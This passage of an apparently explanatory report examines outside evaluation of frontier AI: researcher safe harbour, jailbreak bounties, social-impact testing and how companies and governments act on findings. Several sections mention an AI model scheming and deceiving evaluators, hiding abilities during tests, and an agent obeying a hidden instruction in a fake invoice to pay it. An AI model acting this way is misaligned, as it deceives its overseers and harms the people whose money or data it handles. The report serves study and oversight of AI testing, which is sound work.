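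In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Protection would depend on how researchers behaved, not who they were, and the company would not be the only judge of their behavior. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether somebody had acted in good faith, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed them couldn't count on protection.

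One objection is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. This is a fairly small problem for the legal promise, because anyone who sells a jailbreak or hurts a user has broken the conditions and can still be sued. The technical promise is harder to keep, since the company has to decide what to do about a suspicious account before it knows how the owner will use the model's answers.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and give them traceable API keys, and would be responsible for any misuse. The company would no longer choose individual researchers, but it could still choose which universities take part. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as it does now and let an independent body review appeals. Anyone could start work, but the student with the Zulu questions might lose weeks waiting for a decision on an appeal.

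A company can waive only its own legal claims. It can't protect a researcher from prosecution for generating images that are illegal whatever the purpose, so governments would have to deal with those cases.

More than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour in an open letter in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect those who report them, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. Shared infrastructure matters because a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and its discoverer may currently have to find out how to contact each company.

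### Partial adoption

After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities these terms covered.

HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research on 20 January. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else takes such action, and can display a banner on its HackerOne profile. CyberScoop named no company that had adopted it, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally controlled outside research more tightly. OpenAI chooses the members of its red-teaming network and decides when to use them, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers faults in its information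 systems. The company expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a fault exists, and supports their right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing.

The EU Code of Practice's ban on retaliation may do more than either company's policy, but it is narrower than the 2024 safe harbour proposal because companies can choose among the evaluators who apply. Together, these arrangements cover many parts of the proposal, but none gives an unknown researcher a firm promise of protection from both lawsuits and account bans.

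### Bounties in 2026

The table compares the main bounty programmes. The entries for Google, Meta and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute and describe the rules as of early June.

| Programme | Faults covered | Top reward | Who can take part | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | $35,000 | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Nondisclosure agreement |
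| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Nondisclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, public safety programme | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls | Reportedly $7,500 | The public | Same rules as its security bounty, with additions |
| Google | Security faults and abuse in AI products, including unauthorised actions by the AI | $20,000 | Anyone not under sanctions | Researcher decides when to publish, but should give notice |
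| Meta | Privacy and security faults, such as extraction of training data | $30,000 | The public | Meta gets reasonable time to investigate first |
| xAI | Conventional security faults; model behaviour excluded | $20,000 | Users of HackerOne | Confidential until xAI closes the report |

The Future of Life Institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. In its summary, it credits Meta with bounties for catastrophic risks, but in its more detailed entry it describes Meta's AI bounty as covering only privacy and security.

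A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, participants had to find a single prompt that got answers to all five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The reward was $25,000 when the programme opened in April. On 9 July, OpenAI doubled it and made the programme permanent, beginning with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026).

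Seger and colleagues described safety bounties in 2023 as a way to involve the public without vetting people first. In 2026 the two programmes that pay most for reports of dangerous model behaviour both vet their participants. They have good reason to, since a jailbreak that reveals how to make a biological weapon would be useful to criminals until the company fixed it.

Long-term secrecy is harder to justify. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may disclose that the programme exists and that they took part. But they need Anthropic's consent to discuss the safeguards they attacked or to publish a jailbreak, even if the fix takes months or is already complete. Google's programme covers different faults, but it lets researchers decide when to publish, which shows that a company can pay for reports without controlling publication indefinitely.

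Participants get something like a technical safe harbour. Anthropic gives them free access to a version of its latest model and safeguards, so they can attack it without risking a ban. But this protects them only while they look for the faults Anthropic wants them to find.

Bounties can attract far more people than an outside evaluator employs. In one round described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, or about 16 hours per person, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A later challenge, which lasted just over a week in February 2025, drew 339 people, who held more than 300,000 chats with the model. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000. However, participants in both rounds were all attacking the same kind of safeguard.

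OpenAI's public programme covers more kinds of fault. It launched in March (OpenAI, 2026) and is mainly for faults in agents, such as following hidden instructions in an email and sending the user's private data to a stranger. An attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope. OpenAI may consider other faults case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete remedy. Sources give different figures for the rewards; the table uses the one from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

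The requirement for a discrete remedy excludes many of the complex safety problems for which a large and varied group of testers is most useful. Suppose a chatbot gives women slightly worse career advice than men. The bias may come from many parts of the training data, with no single fault to fix. It also isn't a universal jailbreak or a security fault, and none of the six programmes clearly offers a reward for reporting it.

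### Who measures the social effects

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 sources published later. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from third parties, 13 entirely from developers, and 18 from developers who tested their own models alongside others.

They scored each report on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the labour of people who label data or review harmful content. A report got 0 if it did not cover the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results. Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62.

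This difference exaggerates how much better the outsiders are. An academic paper on bias is counted because it evaluates bias, whereas a developer's report scores zero on each subject it leaves out. Reuel and colleagues largely limited their search for academic work to peer-reviewed papers, and they scored how detailed the reporting was, not whether the tests were sound. The number of evaluations on each subject is more informative. The table gives average scores, with the number of outside evaluations in brackets.

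| Subject | OpenAI's own reports | Outsiders on OpenAI's models | Anthropic's own reports | Outsiders on Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 2.8 (103) | 1.22 | 2.8 (29) |
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 2.8 (263) | 1.33 | 2.9 (98) |
| Unequal performance | 1.18 | 3.0 (76) | 0.67 | 3.0 (34) |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 2.5 (31) | 0.11 | 2.0 (6) |
| Financial cost | 0.24 | 1.0 (33) | 0.22 | 1.0 (12) |
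| Environmental cost | 0.29 | 2.6 (12) | 0.00 | None |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.24 | None | 0.00 | None |

Outsiders do well on subjects they can study with prompts. A researcher needs only an account to compare how a model describes nurses and engineers of different sexes. But she can't learn from the replies how much electricity the training used, or what the company paid the people who labelled its data. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that some computing suppliers won't reveal even a data centre's zip code, without which emissions are hard to estimate.

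Developers mentioned data and moderation labour in only about 12% of their reports. Over time, they also reported on bias and environmental impact less often and in less detail. Meta's reports received the top score on bias up to Llama 2 but no more than 1 from Llama 3 onwards, although Meta continued to report environmental impact in detail for most models.

The interviews suggest that companies chose to report less. An employee of a for-profit developer said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that the environment is a touchy subject and that companies would rather report nothing about it than look bad. The interviewees were few and not representative, but their remarks reveal more about companies' choices than a missing section in a system card does.

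Invited evaluators do little to fill these gaps. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research from their count because the reports mostly cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. A closed model can therefore have several invited evaluators but no outside check on its environmental impact or the conditions of the workers behind it.

Outsiders also choose popular models to evaluate. Models from the United States received the most attention, followed by Chinese ones, while models for less widely spoken languages received much less. The study covers only the properties of models, not effects that depend on how people use them, such as lost jobs or greater inequality.

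### Asking the people affected

Companies could ask the people affected by a model what to test. For *Going Public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. They found that the labs' approach was piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. Participation was expensive, separate teams organised it on their own, and companies had little incentive to be open about it.

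The field has changed a lot since 2023, and the newer evidence is mostly indirect. In interviews by Reuel and colleagues in September 2025, one developer said that companies often run social-impact evaluations only if doing so helps sell a product, affects business results or satisfies a regulator. A nonprofit developer wanted ways for people without technical training to turn their experiences into evaluations. Neither comment suggests that companies had made public participation routine.

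### Contributing to an evaluation and controlling it

People can do much of the work in an evaluation without having much control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, which is the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, money and model access that the test needs. The paper applies this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025.

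Two of the twelve projects were highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, using about 20 hours of high-end computing that a foundation paid for. Two South African universities studied the sentiment of more than 115,000 tweets, using their own machines, volunteers and paid cloud services. Neither project needed access to a closed model, because Sunbird trained its own models and the South African team adapted existing ones.

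African teams that tested commercial models had less independence. For the Uhura benchmark, researchers translated two English tests into six African languages and ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI gave the team free credits and employed several co-authors. The team designed the study and published it independently, but either company could have ended the team's access. Another benchmark, IrokoBench, relied on five separate short-term sources of support. None of the company access programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

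In some projects, African institutions only supplied data. Hospitals in five countries collected ultrasound scans from 120 patients for a study that researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed. The computing ran on a single consumer graphics card, so lack of hardware doesn't explain why the analysis took place in Spain.

Adan and colleagues find a link between independence and infrastructure. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their more useful finding is that teams that controlled only the test design never had more than partial independence.

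Kenya was the only African member of an international network of government AI safety institutes that published three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the February test, Kenyan staff marked the models' Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis for that language. They found that models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave partial harmful instructions. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages, wrote the marking guide and led the analysis.

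Kenya contributed more to the July test of AI agents. It built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Its staff are credited as co-authors. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the rules for scoring them.

Suppose a developer updates one of the models, and Kenya wants to know whether the new version is better at writing fraudulent text messages in Kiswahili. Kenya would need access to the model, computing power, software to run the tasks and permission to reuse the shared material. The public reports don't record that it had any of these. Kenya had added one of its concerns to an evaluation run by others, but it may not have been able to repeat that evaluation when it wanted to.

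Control over scoring matters too. In the July test, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scorer, and most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but another institute had built the scoring system.

Adan and colleagues are careful about the cause, since a report may leave out some of what a participant did and Kenya may have agreed to specialise. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs either. The developers can't have been the only obstacle, because both models in the February test had open weights. Kenya could have downloaded them without permission but would still have needed the computing power to run them.

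Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test lead at least one part of it, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models and computing. They want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. They also want companies to offer renewable access that lasts several years and includes a model's internals when an evaluation requires them. Even without the internals, longer access would let researchers test the next version without reapplying.

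## What companies do with the findings

Companies seldom publish evidence that they acted on what outsiders found. In the largest study of the question, companies documented a specific response, and credited it to the evaluator, for only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) that pointed to a significant risk. They probably fixed some of the other faults without announcing it, but companies that do nothing about a finding rarely have to explain why in public. In a few documented cases, an outside test led to new safeguards or changed how the company tested its model.

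### From a test to a change

Suppose an outside evaluator tests an unreleased AI agent that pays a business's bills. In 12 of 400 runs (3%), the agent follows a hidden instruction in a fake invoice and pays it. Several people have to act before this finding protects any customer, and the process can break down at each step.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The evaluator tells the company which invoices fooled the agent | The evaluator runs out of time before it is sure of the result |
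| Assessment | The company's safety staff confirm the fault and judge how serious it is | They can't reproduce it, or decide that 3% is acceptable |
| Repair | Engineers retrain the agent or add a check on payments | Nobody knows the cause, or the fix also blocks real invoices |
| Retest | The evaluator tries the old invoices again, and some new ones | The evaluator's access has expired |
| Release decision | A senior manager decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | No rule says what failure rate would stop the launch |
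| Policy | Officials consider whether other companies need a rule | They never see the result, or have no power to act on it |

Companies' safety frameworks could settle the release decision in advance, but they often don't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't make clear who has the authority to decide. Without a threshold, a manager can see a test result first and then decide that it is acceptable. It would be better for evaluators to define beforehand which results would cross a threshold and what action should follow, which the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes as a long-term ambition.

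Even a clear result needs someone at the company to act on it. The NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications and technology policy, observes that the effect of a company's internal evaluations depends on how staff communicate them and how much management cares. Outside evaluators have the same difficulty, and they usually aren't present when managers discuss a model's launch. *Audit Cards* (2025) likewise argues that evaluations must be technically rigorous and part of how decisions are made. Evaluators can improve the rigor themselves, but they depend on the company to use the results in its decisions.

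### Findings and public responses since 2023

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, tries to measure how often companies respond. Stephen Casper and three co-authors at the Harvard research centre reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published from March 2023 to August 2026.

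| Stage | Findings | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 | 14% |

The remaining 154 significant findings (86%) had no such response.

To count as adverse, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a credible safety hazard of a kind described in frontier developers' own published frameworks. Companies can't easily dismiss these findings as other people's concerns, because they wrote the frameworks that list the hazards. The researchers also set their criteria for significant risk in advance, which makes it harder to choose criteria that produce a striking result.

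A company's response to a finding counts only if the company itself publicly documents a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributes that measure to the finding. The table shows how this definition applies to the agent that pays fake invoices.

| What the company does | Does it count as a response? |
|---|---|
| Writes in its system card that it added a payment check because of the evaluator's report | Yes, if the check is proportionate |
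| Adds the check and tells only the evaluator | No, because the public has no record of it |
| Announces the check without mentioning the finding | No, because the attribution is missing |
| Fixes the fault and leaves it to the evaluator to say so | No, because the company has to document it |
| Thanks the evaluator and promises to keep improving | No, because it names no specific measure |

"Proportionate" leaves the most room for judgement. A warning to users might be enough if an agent misspells suppliers' names, but not if it sends money to thieves.

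Casper has argued for years that evaluators need deeper access to models, so he is not neutral. But the definition is public, so anyone who finds it too strict can take that into account.

### Silent fixes

The 86% figure measures missing public evidence, so it does not show that companies ignored 86% of the findings. The study concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way outsiders can attribute and verify.

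Companies may have fixed some of the 154 findings without saying so. If *q* is the share they fixed this way, the share of all significant findings left unfixed is 0.86 × (1 − *q*).

| Silent fixes among the 154 | Significant findings left without a fix |
|---|---|
| None | 154 (86%) |
| A quarter | About 116 (65%) |
| Half | 77 (43%) |
| Three quarters | About 39 (22%) |
| All | None |

We can't tell from the published figures which row is right. The true result could be worse than even the top row, because some of the 25 documented measures may not have worked.

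A company can have decent reasons for not announcing a repair. Describing a new filter may help attackers get around it, and the company's lawyers may not want it to admit that outsiders found a fault first. The fault may also disappear by accident when the company trains its next model, in which case nobody knows whether the report made any difference. But announcing a fix for a problem that a respected evaluator found is good publicity, and it would be surprising if companies regularly made expensive repairs and then didn't mention them. Silence is therefore some evidence, though not very strong, that a company hasn't acted on a report.

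The study covers only published findings, so it leaves out anything government institutes told companies in private and any fixes that followed. Companies may well act on private findings more often, because they asked for the test and could still change the model. A single average also can't show whether a company treats UK AISI's reports differently from those of an unknown doctoral student. When the study came out, companies had had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026.

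Three kinds of data would help to separate silent fixes from inaction:

1. Retests. Someone repeats the original test on the current model, which shows whether the fault is still there.
2. Dated records. The evaluator's messages and the company's internal list of faults would show when the company learned of the problem, what it changed and why.
3. A comparison group. If reported faults disappear within six months in 70% of cases, and similar faults that nobody reported disappear in 50%, then reporting made the difference in roughly 20 cases out of 100.

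A confidential survey of evaluators would be an inexpensive start, since many of them heard back from the company afterwards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a more permanent system, in which the company and a public oversight body both receive an evaluator's full report, including the confidential parts, so that the body can hold the company to any corrective action. Others would get anonymous, combined results, such as which kinds of failure keep recurring. The public could then learn that companies had fixed, say, 110 of the 154 faults, without learning how to exploit any of them.

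### Cases in which outside testing changed something

The best-documented response is the one OpenAI gave to the review of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight release. OpenAI listed which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. The reviewers changed how OpenAI tested the model, but not its decision to publish the weights. This is close to a good public response, because readers can see which advice OpenAI declined and judge its reasons.

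UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to update the model's safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The Belfer study could count a documented update like this as a response even if the fix had failed.

In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic released a later version, which it said had largely overcome the problem, and published Apollo's advice in the system card. It is hard to know how much the advice contributed, because Anthropic was also testing and retraining the model at the time.

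Other outside work informs the release decision but has no visible effect on it. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of specialists use a helpful-only model to work through biological scenarios of their own from start to finish. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI says the exercise formed part of its overall assessment for both launches, which is a weaker claim than saying it changed something. To judge whether it did, a reader would need to know what OpenAI would have done if the scores had been worse.

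In all four cases, the companies had invited the evaluators. Someone who finds a fault in a model while using a customer account doesn't get a meeting with the company to present it.

### UK AISI's December 2026 report

An outside test can also be useful when it agrees with the company. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first model to reach the top of the company's scale (ITmedia NEWS, *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に*, 2026). OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open the more advanced functions gradually through Daybreak, a programme for defenders. About a month earlier, OpenAI had paused the model because the model triggered safety protocols (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026).

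Until December, outsiders had to take much of this rating on trust. A sceptic could point out that describing a model as "too dangerous to release in full" also advertises it.

UK AISI then published its test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. It had consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when designing its harder networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. UK AISI says Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

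| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

No human helped the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts its success rate on this network above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

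The conditions favoured the models. The cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9 rightly warns that the result does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. OpenAI's rating measures what the model can do, so switching off the safeguards was the right way to test it. The lack of defenders and the head start are more serious problems, because they made the task easier than a real attack. Even so, the result is consistent with the "Critical" rating, so the rating no longer depends only on OpenAI's word.

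The report came out three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra and two weeks after that of GPT-6.2 Astra. This was too late to affect either launch, although OpenAI may have seen some results earlier. The finding was more immediately useful to people with no influence over OpenAI. The NCSC told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A hospital or a power company can act on that advice whatever OpenAI does, and a count of companies' responses would not include this benefit.

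### When a finding reaches a government

Governments act on findings somewhat more visibly than companies do, but their actions are seldom binding. The Belfer Center study found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. On 2 August 2026, in the last month of the study period, the EU's AI Office gained the power to order corrective measures. The count therefore reflects a time when most governments could do little more than ask for changes, and it may be different in a few years.

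In the United States, politics can also affect how a finding is handled. By November 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. This could help a serious finding reach someone with the authority to act, but it could also lead officials to play down a result that is awkward for the administration or a company it favours.

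The rules that connect findings to decisions are also hard to see. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) writes that the US administration has a largely secret framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. The government handed over 132 pages of records after the campaign group Protect Democracy made a freedom of information request and sued, but Marcus says they reveal very little of the framework. If the threshold for blocking a release is secret, an outside evaluator can't tell whether officials overlooked a bad result or correctly judged that it fell below the threshold.

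### What a test can and can't establish

A company that wants to act on a finding also has to know how far to trust it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can show what a model is able to do but can't establish an upper limit on its abilities. An agent that breaks into a simulated network can break into at least that network, but one that fails might have succeeded if the testers had used it better.

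One test measured whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common fault in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. The model exploited 5% of them on one benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The 5% result had greatly understated what the model could do.

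By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is much weaker evidence than GPT-6.2 Astra's success, because the older model might have succeeded with better tools.

How thorough an evaluation must be depends on the danger. If the worry is misuse by criminals, evaluators only have to find more of a model's capabilities than the criminals will. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because evaluators can have advantages such as a helpful-only version of the model or permission to fine-tune it, but they doubted that evaluations in 2024 met this standard. The advantage also disappears if someone steals the weights, and a hostile government may have better experts than any evaluator.

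Testing has to meet a higher standard if the worry is that the model itself will cause harm. A model acting on its own might use an ability that no human tester thought of, or hide one during the test. Fine-tuning can force a model to show an ability if people have examples of it to train on, but nobody can supply examples of a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

Tests of one model are also an unreliable guide to the next. Several companies assume in their frameworks that a milder ability will appear before a dangerous one and give some warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both may appear at once, for instance if a single improvement in training produces them, which would leave the evaluator with no warning to pass on.

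Evaluators who judge a model only by its observed behaviour probably can't prove that it is safe. But companies and governments make most decisions without proof, and a failed search for dangerous capabilities is stronger evidence when capable people have searched hard. If a strong team spends two months with a helpful-only model and can't get useful help with a weapon, the model is probably safer than one that nobody has tested. It would be reckless to draw the same conclusion from three days of prompts. Access to a model's internals might eventually provide another kind of evidence, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that without that access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

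Evaluators mostly accept these limits. The AI Security Institute has said that the science is too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone can't determine whether a model is safe, and that they need to be combined with codes of practice, incident reports and monitoring after release.

A company should therefore give a bad result more weight than a good one, but it has a commercial incentive to do the opposite. A manager who wants to launch the bill-paying agent can dismiss a bad result by calling the fake invoices unrealistic, and can cite a good result as proof that the agent is safe.

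### The burden of proof

Some critics conclude that outside testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. If nobody restrains a company until someone demonstrates a danger, the company is free to carry on by default, and every danger that testers miss works in its favour. Because AI developers themselves warn of catastrophe, the critics say, they should have to prove that their work is safe. The critics add that tests are of little use without laws that make companies act on the results, and that effort spent on testing could have gone into campaigning for such laws. People may also stop worrying about a model when they hear that outsiders tested it.

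The critics are right that evidence alone does not usually restrain companies. As of August 2026, only one of 211 adverse findings had been followed by binding action. They are also right that a clean test result can reassure people more than it should.

Defenders of testing reply that some laws now call for outside evaluation or give officials power over a model, though these laws are new and leave a lot of room for exceptions. They add that legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists than to pass a law and hope someone will invent one. They also argue that in most countries a product is legal until the legislature decides otherwise, so somebody has to persuade legislators to act, and evaluators' findings are among the best evidence for doing so.

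The claim that testing has drawn effort away from legislation is hard to settle, because nobody can observe what the same people would have done instead. The objection is also weaker than it first appears, because companies could release untested models by default before evaluators existed and would go on doing so if evaluators gave up. Evaluations also can't prove a model safe, whoever runs them, so a developer couldn't meet the burden of proof by passing them. A law that required strict proof of safety would amount to a ban, which some of the critics openly want.

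A more modest version seems workable. Once an evaluator has shown a serious fault, the burden could pass to the company to show that it had fixed the fault before release or explain why the risk was acceptable. The company would not have to prove that the model was safe in general.

### Duties to respond in other industries

American drug law shifted the burden of proof to companies in this way only after a disaster. In 1937 more than 100 people, many of them children, died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a chemical similar to antifreeze. *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*, a newsletter essay, recounts that the manufacturer had tested it for appearance, fragrance and flavour but not for safety. A 1938 law required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. Standards became stricter again after thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects.

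Drugs are an imperfect comparison for AI. A drug has a fixed formula and a short list of uses, so a trial can cover most of what matters, whereas a chatbot has millions of uses and its developer may change it every month. It would be easier to borrow the rules about what happens after somebody finds a fault in a drug.

Outside evaluators such as METR can't force AI companies to act on their findings, and the companies have no general duty to reply comparable to the one in US aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't force anyone to follow its advice either. But when it makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must answer in writing within 90 days and say whether it will comply. The aviation regulator can then make it illegal to keep flying an aircraft without a particular repair.

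The rules for inspecting financial auditors suggest a way to handle secrecy about faults in AI models. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up inspections of the firms that audit American public companies. Inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential if the firm corrects them within 12 months, and become public if it doesn't. A similar rule would suit jailbreaks rather well, though a year would be far too long. The AI company would have time to fix a jailbreak before attackers heard about it, and the finding would become public if the company did nothing.

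AI companies have shown some interest in the securities industry's model of self-regulation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the securities industry regulates its own brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, but an AI body that could only run tests would produce more findings without giving anyone a stronger reason to act on them.

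The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It recommends formal mechanisms for giving evaluators access, responding to findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up. For the bill-paying agent, this could mean that the company has 30 days to reply to the finding, the evaluator gets access again to test the repair, and an official can delay the launch if the agent still pays fake invoices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also proposes that companies respond publicly to recommendations from evaluators who work inside them.

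A rule that made companies answer every finding in public, and perhaps delay a launch, could backfire if it applied only to those that invite evaluators. A company could then avoid the rule by inviting nobody. To prevent this, the rule would also have to make companies let outsiders test their models, or cover findings from uninvited researchers.
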